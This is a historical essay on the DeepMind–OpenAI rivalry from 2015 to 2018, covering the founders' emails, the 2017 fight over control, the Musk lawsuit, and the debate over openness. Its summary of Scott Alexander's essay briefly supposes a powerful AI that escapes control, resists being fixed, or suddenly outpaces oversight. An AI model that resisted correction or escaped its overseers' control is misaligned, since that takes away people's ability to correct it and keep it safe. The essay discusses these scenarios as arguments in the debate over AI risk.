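# The rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI, 2015 to 2018, and the argument over how fast AI should be developed

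## The two laboratories, the records, and what counts as a race

DeepMind and OpenAI are artificial intelligence laboratories that set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Its founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and for the next three years they measured themselves against DeepMind. People have argued ever since about whether the two laboratories were racing, and whether that did any harm.

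### The laboratories and their work

Hassabis, a chess prodigy who later took a doctorate in neuroscience, led DeepMind throughout. According to Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), he wanted AGI chiefly as a tool for science, to solve open problems in biology and physics. OpenAI had four leading figures. Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in young companies. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. Greg Brockman, a software engineer, handled hiring and much of the daily business, and Ilya Sutskever came from Google to lead the research. A few days before the launch, Altman and Musk exchanged drafts of the announcement, which survive in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. The drafts gave the goal as advancing digital intelligence in whatever way would most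 benefit humanity, with no duty to earn a return.

DeepMind was much larger than OpenAI, which had 55 staff in July 2017. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, estimated as an outsider that DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 were around $250 million, excluding computing. OpenAI (2024), in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, gave the non-profit's total donations up to that year as less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everybody else. On those figures, DeepMind spent more in one year than OpenAI's non-profit collected in eight years.

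Nobody built an AGI in these years, and it was unclear what would count as one. In a draft of OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, Altman described AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work, which leaves open who would judge that and how. Estimates of how far off AGI was also changed quickly. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field still lacked key ideas and was doing "pretty badly with language". By July 2017 he thought computers fast enough for AGI might arrive in as little as four years, with the right algorithm two to four years behind.

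Compute is the processing power used to train AI systems, often counted in graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. In June 2017, Sutskever explained to Musk why compute had begun to matter more. A laboratory can use it to run many experiments side by side or to run one big experiment quickly, and he credited the big, quick experiments with 95% of progress. Large clusters had once helped only with running experiments side by side, so a university group could keep up with Google. Then engineers learned to use hundreds of processors for a single experiment, and he estimated that the smallest competitive cluster became 10 to 100 times larger.

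In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. Often the environment is a game and the opponent is a copy of the program. This is called self-play, and it makes the game harder as the program improves. DeepMind used these methods for AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, and OpenAI used them for a program that played the video game Dota 2. Because both laboratories liked to show their progress in public matches, each could see roughly how the other was doing.

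| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman suggests to Musk that someone other than Google should build AGI first |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI's founders announce the laboratory |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players |
| 11 August 2017 | OpenAI's program beats leading professionals at one-against-one Dota 2 |
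| September 2017 | Talks about a for-profit OpenAI under Musk's control collapse |
| December 2017 | DeepMind presents AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter, with a promise to stop competing in certain conditions |
| 26 December 2018 | Musk tells OpenAI's leaders that it has no chance of mattering next to DeepMind |

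### What counts as a race

For the purposes of the argument about pace, a race is a contest in which each side thinks finishing first matters greatly and changes its behaviour because of the other's progress. Much competition does not meet this definition.

Scientists often compete for credit, and the loser misses a prize or a headline but then usually builds on the winner's result. Some of the dealings between the two laboratories fit this pattern. In July 2017, Sutskever reported to Musk, as good news, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump. The laboratories also competed for staff, but companies can do that without pursuing the same goal. Brockman's February 2016 list of rival salary offers included Facebook and Apple as well as Google and DeepMind, so a high bid for a researcher is poor evidence of a race to AGI.

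The rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI differed from an arms race, in which states fear each other's military strength and no court has authority over them. The two laboratories were subject to laws, published papers and lost employees to each other. But when OpenAI changed direction in 2017, its founders were thinking about competition from states as well as from DeepMind. In July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI, adding that it was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a three-step path whose last step was a government project.

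Four questions help to tell whether DeepMind and OpenAI were racing and what came of it:

- Did each side think that being first mattered greatly?
- Did it watch the other's progress?
- Did it act faster, or differently, because of the other?
- Did it give up safety?

Beliefs about the stakes are the easiest to document, because people state them. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Even these statements call for caution, because the founders were often writing to a donor who already feared DeepMind and whose money they needed. Watching the other side proves little by itself, since every serious laboratory reads its competitors' papers.

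The hardest question is whether one laboratory acted because of the other. A laboratory might buy more processors because its next experiment needs them, and would then have bought them even without a rival. Good evidence would be a decision that came soon after news of the rival, that the decision-makers attributed to the rival, and that they had little other reason to make.

A race may lead laboratories to give up safety, but this is not part of the definition of a race. A laboratory can hurry and still keep all its precautions, or neglect them when it has no competitor. Showing that safety was lost requires identifying a precaution that somebody had adopted or promised, such as Altman's proposal of November 2015 that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. People seldom write down that they are cutting corners, so the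 lack of any mention in the emails is weak evidence either way.

All four questions apply to each laboratory separately. If OpenAI hurried because of DeepMind but DeepMind paid little attention to OpenAI, "pursuit" would be a better word than "race".

### The record and how it can mislead

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's side comes from a lawsuit. Musk, who by then ran a competing company called xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit mission. OpenAI replied that March with a post containing a few old emails, which VentureBeat described as heavily redacted. Court filings brought out many more. In December, OpenAI (2024) published a second, larger selection in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and the 2026 trial added further exhibits, some without the earlier redactions. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails, with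 every message checked against its original and those from OpenAI's posts marked. The collection is convenient to work from, but it lacks whatever the litigants left out.

The litigants could change the sense of a conversation by quoting only part of it. In one filing Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed a longer stretch of the notes from that call, in which Musk asked how to move from a non-profit to some kind of corporation that would still be philanthropic in essence. OpenAI's own captions also need checking against the messages they describe. Its December 2024 timeline summarised Musk's message of 31 January 2018 as a warning that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. In the message, Musk named two ways to avoid failure, a major expansion of OpenAI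 and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". He called Tesla the only path a day later, in a different email.

These quarrels concern OpenAI's legal form and who wanted it changed. Both sides chose letters with that dispute in mind, so remarks about DeepMind mostly got in by accident, which makes biased selection less of a worry. But both sides benefited if Google looked frightening, because that helped OpenAI explain why it needed billions of dollars and Musk explain why he had given money to a charity.

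The redactions did remove evidence about the rivalry. In an email of 26 December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind at zero. In the copy that OpenAI published in 2024, he writes that humanity's future is "in the hands of" someone whose name is blacked out. The text after a link to an article is also blacked out, and the replies are missing. The court exhibit, which Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins* reproduced in 2026, shows the name "Demis" and, after the link, the sentence "And they are doing a lot more than this." It also includes Altman's reply of 30 December, in which he asked for a meeting about how to raise the percentage and said that OpenAI had a good plan but was "not executing nearly fast enough". Musk answered that OpenAI was no serious counterweight to DeepMind and would only fall further behind.

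Readers in 2024 could learn from the email that Musk despaired of OpenAI. Only the fuller copy connects his fear to Hassabis by name and shows Altman, OpenAI's chief, responding to a comparison with DeepMind by saying that he wants to go faster. That response is direct evidence of Altman's view on speed, or at least of what he was willing to tell Musk.

OpenAI also made a smaller cut to a list of possible board members that Brockman sent Musk in January 2018. OpenAI's December 2024 copy has six blanks. After the sixth, the compiled archive keeps a remark that the candidate led the Partnership on AI, an industry body "originally created by Demis to steal OpenAI's thunder". Readers of OpenAI's version could not have known that this remark was missing. Whether or not Brockman was right about Hassabis's motive, the remark is evidence of how suspiciously OpenAI's leaders viewed DeepMind's moves.

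Dates also need checking, because so much depends on the order of events. OpenAI's copy of the quarrel of 20 September 2017 gives the same time, 2:17 p.m., for Musk's two replies and Altman's. In the version from the court file, Musk's second reply came about fifty minutes after his first, and Altman replied the next morning. The date of Musk's departure is also unclear. He said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018, but on 25 March his adviser Shivon Zilis told him that he was technically still on the board and should send a line resigning with effect from 20 February. The Internal Tech Emails issue with the December 2018 exchange also misdates some messages about a paid version of ChatGPT to August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

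The founders also telephoned and met often, and the records miss whatever they never wrote down. Anyone looking for signs of a race would look at fundraising and hardware, but when Altman offered to discuss both with Musk in December 2018, he said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email".

The largest gap in the records is on DeepMind's side. Neither Google nor DeepMind was a party to the case, and the published collections contain almost no internal DeepMind correspondence, so historians have to rely on interviews and biographies for the views of people there. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours for his book, and also drew on people with reason to disagree with him, including Sutskever and Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis, his co-founder. Such interviews can reveal motives that no email contains, but they were collected after OpenAI had become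 famous, and a man asked in the 2020s whether he worried about OpenAI in 2016 knows what happened next. Historians can therefore follow OpenAI's conduct almost week by week in places, but have to piece together DeepMind's from its public acts and later recollections. This makes a lack of evidence that DeepMind hurried a much weaker sign that it didn't than the same lack would be for OpenAI.

Where letters from the time and testimony at the trial disagree, the letters deserve more weight, because the witnesses spoke with hindsight and had large interests at stake. Altman told the jury that he and his colleagues had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". That fits the emails of 2017, but he was defending himself against a man who, by his account, had wanted such control. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was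 worth about $30 billion.

### The verdict

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

Those claims were that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly. The jurors did not reach the substance of either claim, so no court has decided whose history of OpenAI's early years is right. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, says that under the verdict form's instructions, jurors who found a claim had been filed too late did not need to answer whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. The trial lawyer Ray Seilie made a similar point in Axios' *In Musk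 v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, saying the case left open how much freedom a non-profit has to restructure after making promises to donors and the public.

Musk vowed to appeal but, according to Mondaq, had not filed a notice of appeal by August 2026. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open then, and a mediator was working on a settlement. Even a ruling on the merits in May would have been about what OpenAI owed its donors. The jury did not have to decide whether the founders were right to fear DeepMind, or whether that fear made anyone build AI faster.

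## The case for founding a rival to Google's laboratory

Altman set out the argument that led to OpenAI in an email to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. He had wondered whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator and thought he could get many of the top 50 or so people in the field. He proposed that a non-profit hold the technology on behalf of the world and that the staff get start-up-style rewards if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the court file, and its wording matches the compiled archive.

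Spelled out, this is the counterweight argument, and it needs five premises:

1. Nobody can stop the development of AI.
2. Somebody will therefore build it first, and being first will matter.
3. Google, on its own, would be a bad winner.
4. A new laboratory could get there before Google, or stay close enough to balance it.
5. Starting that laboratory would not make matters worse.

Altman stated or clearly implied the first four. He did not mention the fifth, but the conclusion needs it, because even if AI is bound to come, a second laboratory could make its arrival more dangerous.

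### What the founders argued

Altman gave no reasons for thinking AI unstoppable, but there was good evidence that large companies wanted it badly. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, auctioned his services and those of two students. Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu bid, and Hinton ended the auction at $44 million in order to join Google, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by ABS News Service as *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023). No single laboratory could have ended that competition by staying out of it.

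Altman asked only whether anybody could stop AI, though, not whether anybody could slow it down. A new laboratory might speed up AI's arrival, which would matter a great deal to anyone who thought that safety research needed time. Altman did promise in May to support all regulation, and in June he mentioned a letter on the subject, which he planned to hold back until the laboratory was under way.

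The founders also assumed that being first would matter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified at the 2026 trial, agreed. He told the court that the company that first developed AGI would have "a very big advantage", and ABC News reported that he expected its lead to keep growing. There would be much less reason to found a rival quickly if several laboratories reached AGI within months of each other and none could shut the others out.

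Musk thought the danger was close. In February 2016 he guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. That may be a sensible rule for one company, but if two laboratories follow it, each will think the other is further ahead than it is.

The founders had several reasons for thinking Google would be a bad winner, and they seldom kept them apart. Brockman told a possible recruit that he wanted to avoid turning anyone into "a quadrillion-dollar company or omnipotent surveillance state", according to Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too*. Musk thought that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not care enough whether humanity survived. He also feared Hassabis personally, and in a 2025 deposition he described his fear of "a unipolar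 world" in which Hassabis alone controlled AI. A non-profit might deal with the profit motive, and outside supervision might restrain Page, but only having several independent owners of AI would prevent a unipolar world.

Google already had a competitor in 2015. Facebook had offered DeepMind's founders more money than Google did, and after losing them it hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to build its own laboratory. The Journal's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* reported Musk's testimony that Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015, and that "there was no counterbalance". This was an overstatement, but Musk and Altman distrusted Facebook too, so its competition with Google was little comfort to them.

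On 24 June Altman sent Musk the details of the plan. The mission was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and thought was the safest one. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The researchers' main financial reward would be a stake in Y Combinator's companies, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk replied "Agree on all", but this board never formed. Musk did not want to work with Gates, and Moskovitz gave money but little time.

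The June plan conflated overtaking Google with counterbalancing it. To overtake Google, a laboratory has to move faster, and if it succeeds it holds the same power that Google would have held, which under Altman's plan would have belonged to five people. A laboratory can counterbalance Google from second place, but it has to stay near the front for as long as the contest lasts. Brockman made the case for balance in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a fact-checker at *Wired*. He wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they "could keep any one bad actor in check", though he added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

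### The premise they hardly examined

Brockman's remark is about the closest thing in the early emails to a reason why a second laboratory would not make matters worse. In November 2015 he also hoped to enter the field as "a neutral group" that collaborated widely and got people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. He did not address how Google would react in either remark. Google might have worked faster, become more secretive or ignored OpenAI, and Altman and Musk never discuss in the 2015 emails which was likely.

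One outsider, whose name is withheld in the archive, did challenge them, warning Musk on 2 January 2016 that OpenAI's approach "may increase the risk to the world". The exchange was about whether to give AI away as open source, not whether the laboratory should exist. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

The gap matters more because the argument is easy to reuse. Anyone who distrusts the existing laboratories can say that AGI is coming anyway and that a more careful group should get there first. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Mallaby called the early talks between Musk and Altman a "competitive safety thing" because they were all about being safer than DeepMind. He pointed out that Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI with the same complaint about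 OpenAI. Each group may have been right about the laboratory it distrusted, but each also added another competitor.

The founders could have defended the missing premise by arguing that, if Google was going to be careless anyway, a rival with higher standards might train safety researchers, press governments for rules and shame Google into doing better, and that this might be worth some lost time. Nobody made this case in the emails in 2015, when the founders could still have decided against a second laboratory. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", so he had at least come to see the danger by then.

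### Page, the safety board and "Freemind"

On 28 April 2026, Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over future digital life-forms, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived.

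That last claim rests on Musk's testimony. The quarrel itself has better support. The New York Times placed it at a three-day party for Musk's birthday in Napa Valley in July 2015, and interviewed two of the guests. Its account includes the insult but describes somewhat milder opinions from Page, who expected people to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best winning.

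The date of the argument between Musk and Page is uncertain. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, excerpted in Readly's *The control key* (2023), places it at a birthday party in 2013, also in Napa Valley. Musk said in his deposition that it happened at Page's house. They probably had the argument more than once, since Isaacson describes Musk raising the subject almost obsessively during late-night talks.

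If the decisive quarrel was in July 2015, it cannot have been the origin of OpenAI, because Altman had proposed the laboratory in May and Musk had accepted the outline in June. An earlier quarrel could explain why Musk was so receptive, but the idea still came from Altman. In April 2016, when a newspaper asked about his fears, Musk wrote that no one company or person should control AI and that "that is why we created OpenAI". He didn't mention Page, though he is unlikely to have wanted to discuss a private quarrel in the press.

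Musk had also tried and failed to buy DeepMind. He had already invested $5 million in the company, which Isaacson calls a way to monitor it, when he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to outbid Google for it in late 2013. According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), they spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis from a closet at a Los Angeles party, and Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. Mallaby's biography, in a passage quoted in *Book review*, an essay on the website LessWrong, describes Musk as still bitter a year later and wanting nobody to build AI if he couldn't. That is Mallaby's interpretation, and his book draws heavily on Hassabis. The Skype call suggests that Musk objected to Page's control before he lost the bid.

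DeepMind's founders also worried about Google, and as a condition of the sale they insisted that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee their AGI technology. The board met only once, on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Page, Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt came from Google. The outsiders included Musk, the investor Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. According to three people familiar with the meeting, cited in ABS News Service's reprint, the founders said they were pushing ahead but knew the risks were serious. Suleyman gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", about disinformation and lost jobs, and argued that Google would have to share its wealth with people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed, but Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page sided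 with Schmidt.

That November, Musk wanted to call the new laboratory "Freemind". According to The Verge, he explained that it would make digital intelligence freely available to all, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Brockman had suggested "Axon", but Musk thought it sounded too much like Exxon, according to PC Gamer. In February 2016 Musk complained to Brockman about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but gave no example of anything Hassabis had done to deserve the description. Mallaby writes that Musk's evidence for calling Hassabis an evil genius was that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

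### The single-project plan

Musk may have been describing, in hostile terms, something Hassabis did want. In passages quoted in *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to concentrate on creating safe superintelligence. His models were the Manhattan Project and the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*, where gifted children prepare for a war with aliens. Mallaby calls this the "singleton" scenario and says it came up in conversation from time to time, which makes it more a hope than a worked-out plan.

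People had plausible reasons to think one laboratory would be safer than two. A team with no competitor can stop when a test goes badly, or spend a year checking a system before anybody uses it, without falling behind a rival. If there are two teams, each has to consider what the other will do during that year, and everyone's safety may depend on the less careful one. Having two teams also splits up the few people who understand the risks.

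Like Hassabis, Altman wanted a Manhattan Project for AI, with many of the best people in one place. If he had recruited them, he would have had something like Hassabis's single project under different owners. Their disagreement was over who should be in charge.

Mallaby writes that believers in the single project saw OpenAI's founding as the Fall, the moment when evil entered the garden. Hassabis was also angry for a simpler reason: he believed that Musk and Hoffman, whom DeepMind had invited to the SpaceX meeting in good faith, had used the plans they heard there to double-cross him. The emails support part of this. Musk had agreed to Altman's outline seven weeks before the meeting, so he was helping to supervise one laboratory while planning another. But the plan for a rival predated the meeting, and none of the 2015 emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*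 passes on anything Musk heard there.

The single project might have failed anyway, because Facebook and Baidu were unlikely to close their laboratories and send their scientists to Hassabis. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, but his LessWrong reviewer thinks Mallaby's evidence suggests that Altman and Musk triggered it for their own reasons.

A greater weakness is that the plan depends entirely on who runs the project and who can check them. One team may well be safer than two if its leader is careful and honest, but if he isn't, there is no second team to expose his mistakes or hire staff who want to leave. The safety board was supposed to provide a check, but it met only once. By 2017 DeepMind's founders were trying to break away from Google, so they did not fully trust its owners either.

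Hassabis later came close to conceding the point. In a biography passage that the LessWrong user williamkiely excerpts, he says he had wanted a safety arrangement with Google that did not depend on trust, but that this was very difficult in practice. He thought even a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". If he is right, the safety of a single project depends on the character of whoever is in charge. Musk could have used this to argue for a second laboratory, but the same doubt applies equally to any board that OpenAI might set up.

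### The control dispute of 2017

By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise money for compute, and they had to decide who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive. In messages that OpenAI published, his adviser Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent.

On 13 September Musk set out his terms for the board. He would have the right to appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats, so he would "unequivocally have initial control". He said this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or more likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With 16 members, he would have a quarter of the votes. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had asked to join was against them by then.

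This was a real concession, but it depended on Musk's consent. Under his terms, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could keep a newcomer out, and Musk could appoint four directors.

A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman the letter headed "Honest Thoughts". They still wanted to work with Musk, and offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire. But they would not accept a structure that gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. He insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk had called their ability to resign their greatest power, but this did not reassure them. They replied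 that once a company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual.

They then applied Musk's argument about Hassabis to Musk himself. They shared his fear of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, so they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. The reasoning is sound, because if the trouble with DeepMind is that one man might end up controlling AGI, it makes little difference which man it is or how good his intentions are. The letter is also better evidence of sincerity than most of what the founders wrote about DeepMind, since they risked losing Musk's money by telling him he might become a dictator and risked nothing by agreeing with him about Hassabis.

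They had doubts about Altman too. They could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing Musk about control. They wrote that they had not been "seriously considering the implications of success" because it had seemed so hubristic. OpenAI was almost two years old by then, and its founders had thought hard about the consequences of Google winning but much less about those of their own success.

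Sutskever and Brockman believed another structure could rule out a dictatorship, but they did not describe one. Musk did not answer their point about control. He wrote that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. ABC News reported that at the trial nine years later, each side accused the other of having wanted control.

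## Whether publishing research would calm the race or speed it

By 2017 OpenAI's founders could not agree on whom to trust with control of AGI. In December 2015 they had publicly argued that giving everybody AI would avoid this problem, because it would then matter much less who ran the laboratory that built it.

Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the launch statement that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Ariel Conn's repost on the day of the launch, *OpenAI Announced* (2015), and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both have this wording, but the copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) lacks "safely". The omission is odd because the word would have helped OpenAI when Musk accused it of abandoning openness. Brockman and Sutskever also did not promise that OpenAI would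 release everything, only that it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world.

Musk and Altman went further in an interview that month with the journalist Steven Levy, which the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quotes at length in *Should AI Be Open?*. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but said it would be open source and usable by everyone instead of only by Google. Levy asked whether this would empower Dr. Evil. Altman answered that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as people contain criminals because most people are good and act together. He thought a single, vastly more powerful AI with nothing to counteract it would be much worse.

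Sharing AI widely would protect people from its misuse only if the AIs were roughly equal, most of their owners were decent, and a defender with an AI could stop an attacker with one. Altman's comparison with human society gives some reason to think most owners would be decent, but little reason to expect the AIs to be equal or the defence to succeed.

He had been more careful in private. His June 2015 plan for Musk included an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and in November he had proposed the bylaw on dangerous releases. He may have changed his mind by December, but more likely he was simplifying for an interview.

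### Alexander's objection

Alexander published his essay on the blog Slate Star Codex six days after the launch. He opens with an invented history in which a group of elites in 1920 worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They fund their own research and find a bomb that needs no uranium. Anybody can build it from Model T Ford parts, but a small mistake will blow up a hemisphere. They send the instructions to every household so that no country can dominate the others, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

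He then imagines two builders of AI. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving his team enough of a lead to work slowly. Publication removes that lead. Dr. Good works out the principles of AI and waits before building it, but he also posts what he knows on the internet, where Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches it on, so the most careless person with access to the designs sets the pace for everyone.

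Alexander thought two things would make this disastrous. The first was a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in capability. His example was an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has proved a famous mathematical conjecture by 1 February. He pointed out that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only a few tens of thousands more passed before hominids had nuclear weapons. He suggested that researchers might need only to discover the principles behind a cow's intelligence, and could get the rest by greatly increasing the number of simulated neurons. This history is weak evidence of how quickly one machine would improve, because people got from spears to nuclear weapons largely by accumulating knowledge over many generations.

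His other assumption was that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. Computers follow instructions literally, whatever their programmers meant, and even Google Maps had occasionally suggested driving off a cliff. Google can fix an error like that, but a powerful AI might resist being fixed.

The point about Dr. Amoral depends only on caution taking time and on his being able to use what Dr. Good publishes. Both could be true even if AI improved slowly over decades, though a careless release would probably do less damage in that case, since other people would have comparable systems and time to respond. Two of Alexander's stronger claims do depend on a sudden jump. He says that giving everyone an AI would be pointless, because hardly any time would pass between the first useful AI and the moment when nobody controlled it. He also says that tests on a cow-level AI would reveal little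 about how it would behave once superhuman.

Alexander also argued that the founders' remedy, openness, didn't fit the future they feared. If AI improves slowly, competitors and governments can deal with a company that becomes too powerful, as they did with Microsoft. If a company's AI could improve fast enough to defeat the American military before the government noticed, there would be no time to spread AI around, and if that AI also obeyed its owner, publishing its designs would risk giving them to someone malicious. Openness would therefore help most between these extremes, where one company could pull far enough ahead to dominate but others could still catch up if they had its designs. Alexander complained that he couldn't tell which future the founders had in mind.

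That middle case may be more likely than he allowed, since a company can gain great power without challenging an army, and regulators are often slow. He was also unusually relaxed about the danger the founders feared most. He thought it would be "sort of scary" if Google secretly took over the world, but not comparable with the destruction of humanity. Anyone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction will value spreading AI more than he did.

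Bill Hibbard replied to Alexander in March 2016 in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted the public to oppose secret, large-scale AI projects, and he believed the first human-level AI would need large computing resources. If so, a hobbyist could download the designs but not run them. Alexander's own reason for expecting a jump supports this reply, because each tenfold increase in the number of neurons requires more hardware. But a careless company or government might have the hardware, and by the end of his essay Alexander was writing about rival teams, not hobbyists.

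After talking to people in the field, he thought that the competition was heating up and that several teams were moving faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI seemed to him an act of desperation by people who cared about safety and needed help from academics and open-source programmers to keep up. He hoped that its leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly", and Altman had proposed such a process four weeks earlier.

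### The exchange of 2 January 2016

Hassabis was the outsider who warned Musk about openness on 2 January 2016. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the trial copy, which includes his name. Hassabis said he had noticed Musk and Altman praising open-source AI in interviews, and presumed Musk realised that it was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He linked to Alexander's essay, said there were other important considerations, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

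Hassabis had a stake in the argument, because he ran the laboratory that Musk thought was ahead and could lose that lead if everybody shared their designs. But he was also inviting the people who had just founded a rival to DeepMind to discuss safety, and the published thread contains no reply to him.

Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman within minutes, and Sutskever replied to them within the hour without disputing its argument. He wrote that if there was a hard takeoff, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He therefore wanted OpenAI to share less as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in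 brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

Altman had told the public that openness would protect them from a single dominant AI. Sutskever favored sharing everything for the time being because it would help OpenAI compete for staff with DeepMind and other laboratories. Both men may have been sincere, since a policy can have two purposes, but OpenAI would no longer need openness for hiring once it had enough staff.

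Sutskever's plan also works best if AI improves gradually, because a laboratory can then see that it is getting close and stop publishing in time. But he was responding to an argument about a hard takeoff, in which AI improves suddenly. His plan would be least reliable in that case, because the last safe moment to stop might pass before anyone noticed, and a laboratory can't withdraw ideas that others have already read.

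The exchange became important in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of turning into a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft. In March 2024 OpenAI published Sutskever's email to show that Musk had understood that its mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI. *Fortune* (2024) also took the emails to mean that he had agreed. His reply, "Yup", is weak evidence, but he approved something similar in March 2016, when a fact-checker at *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research.

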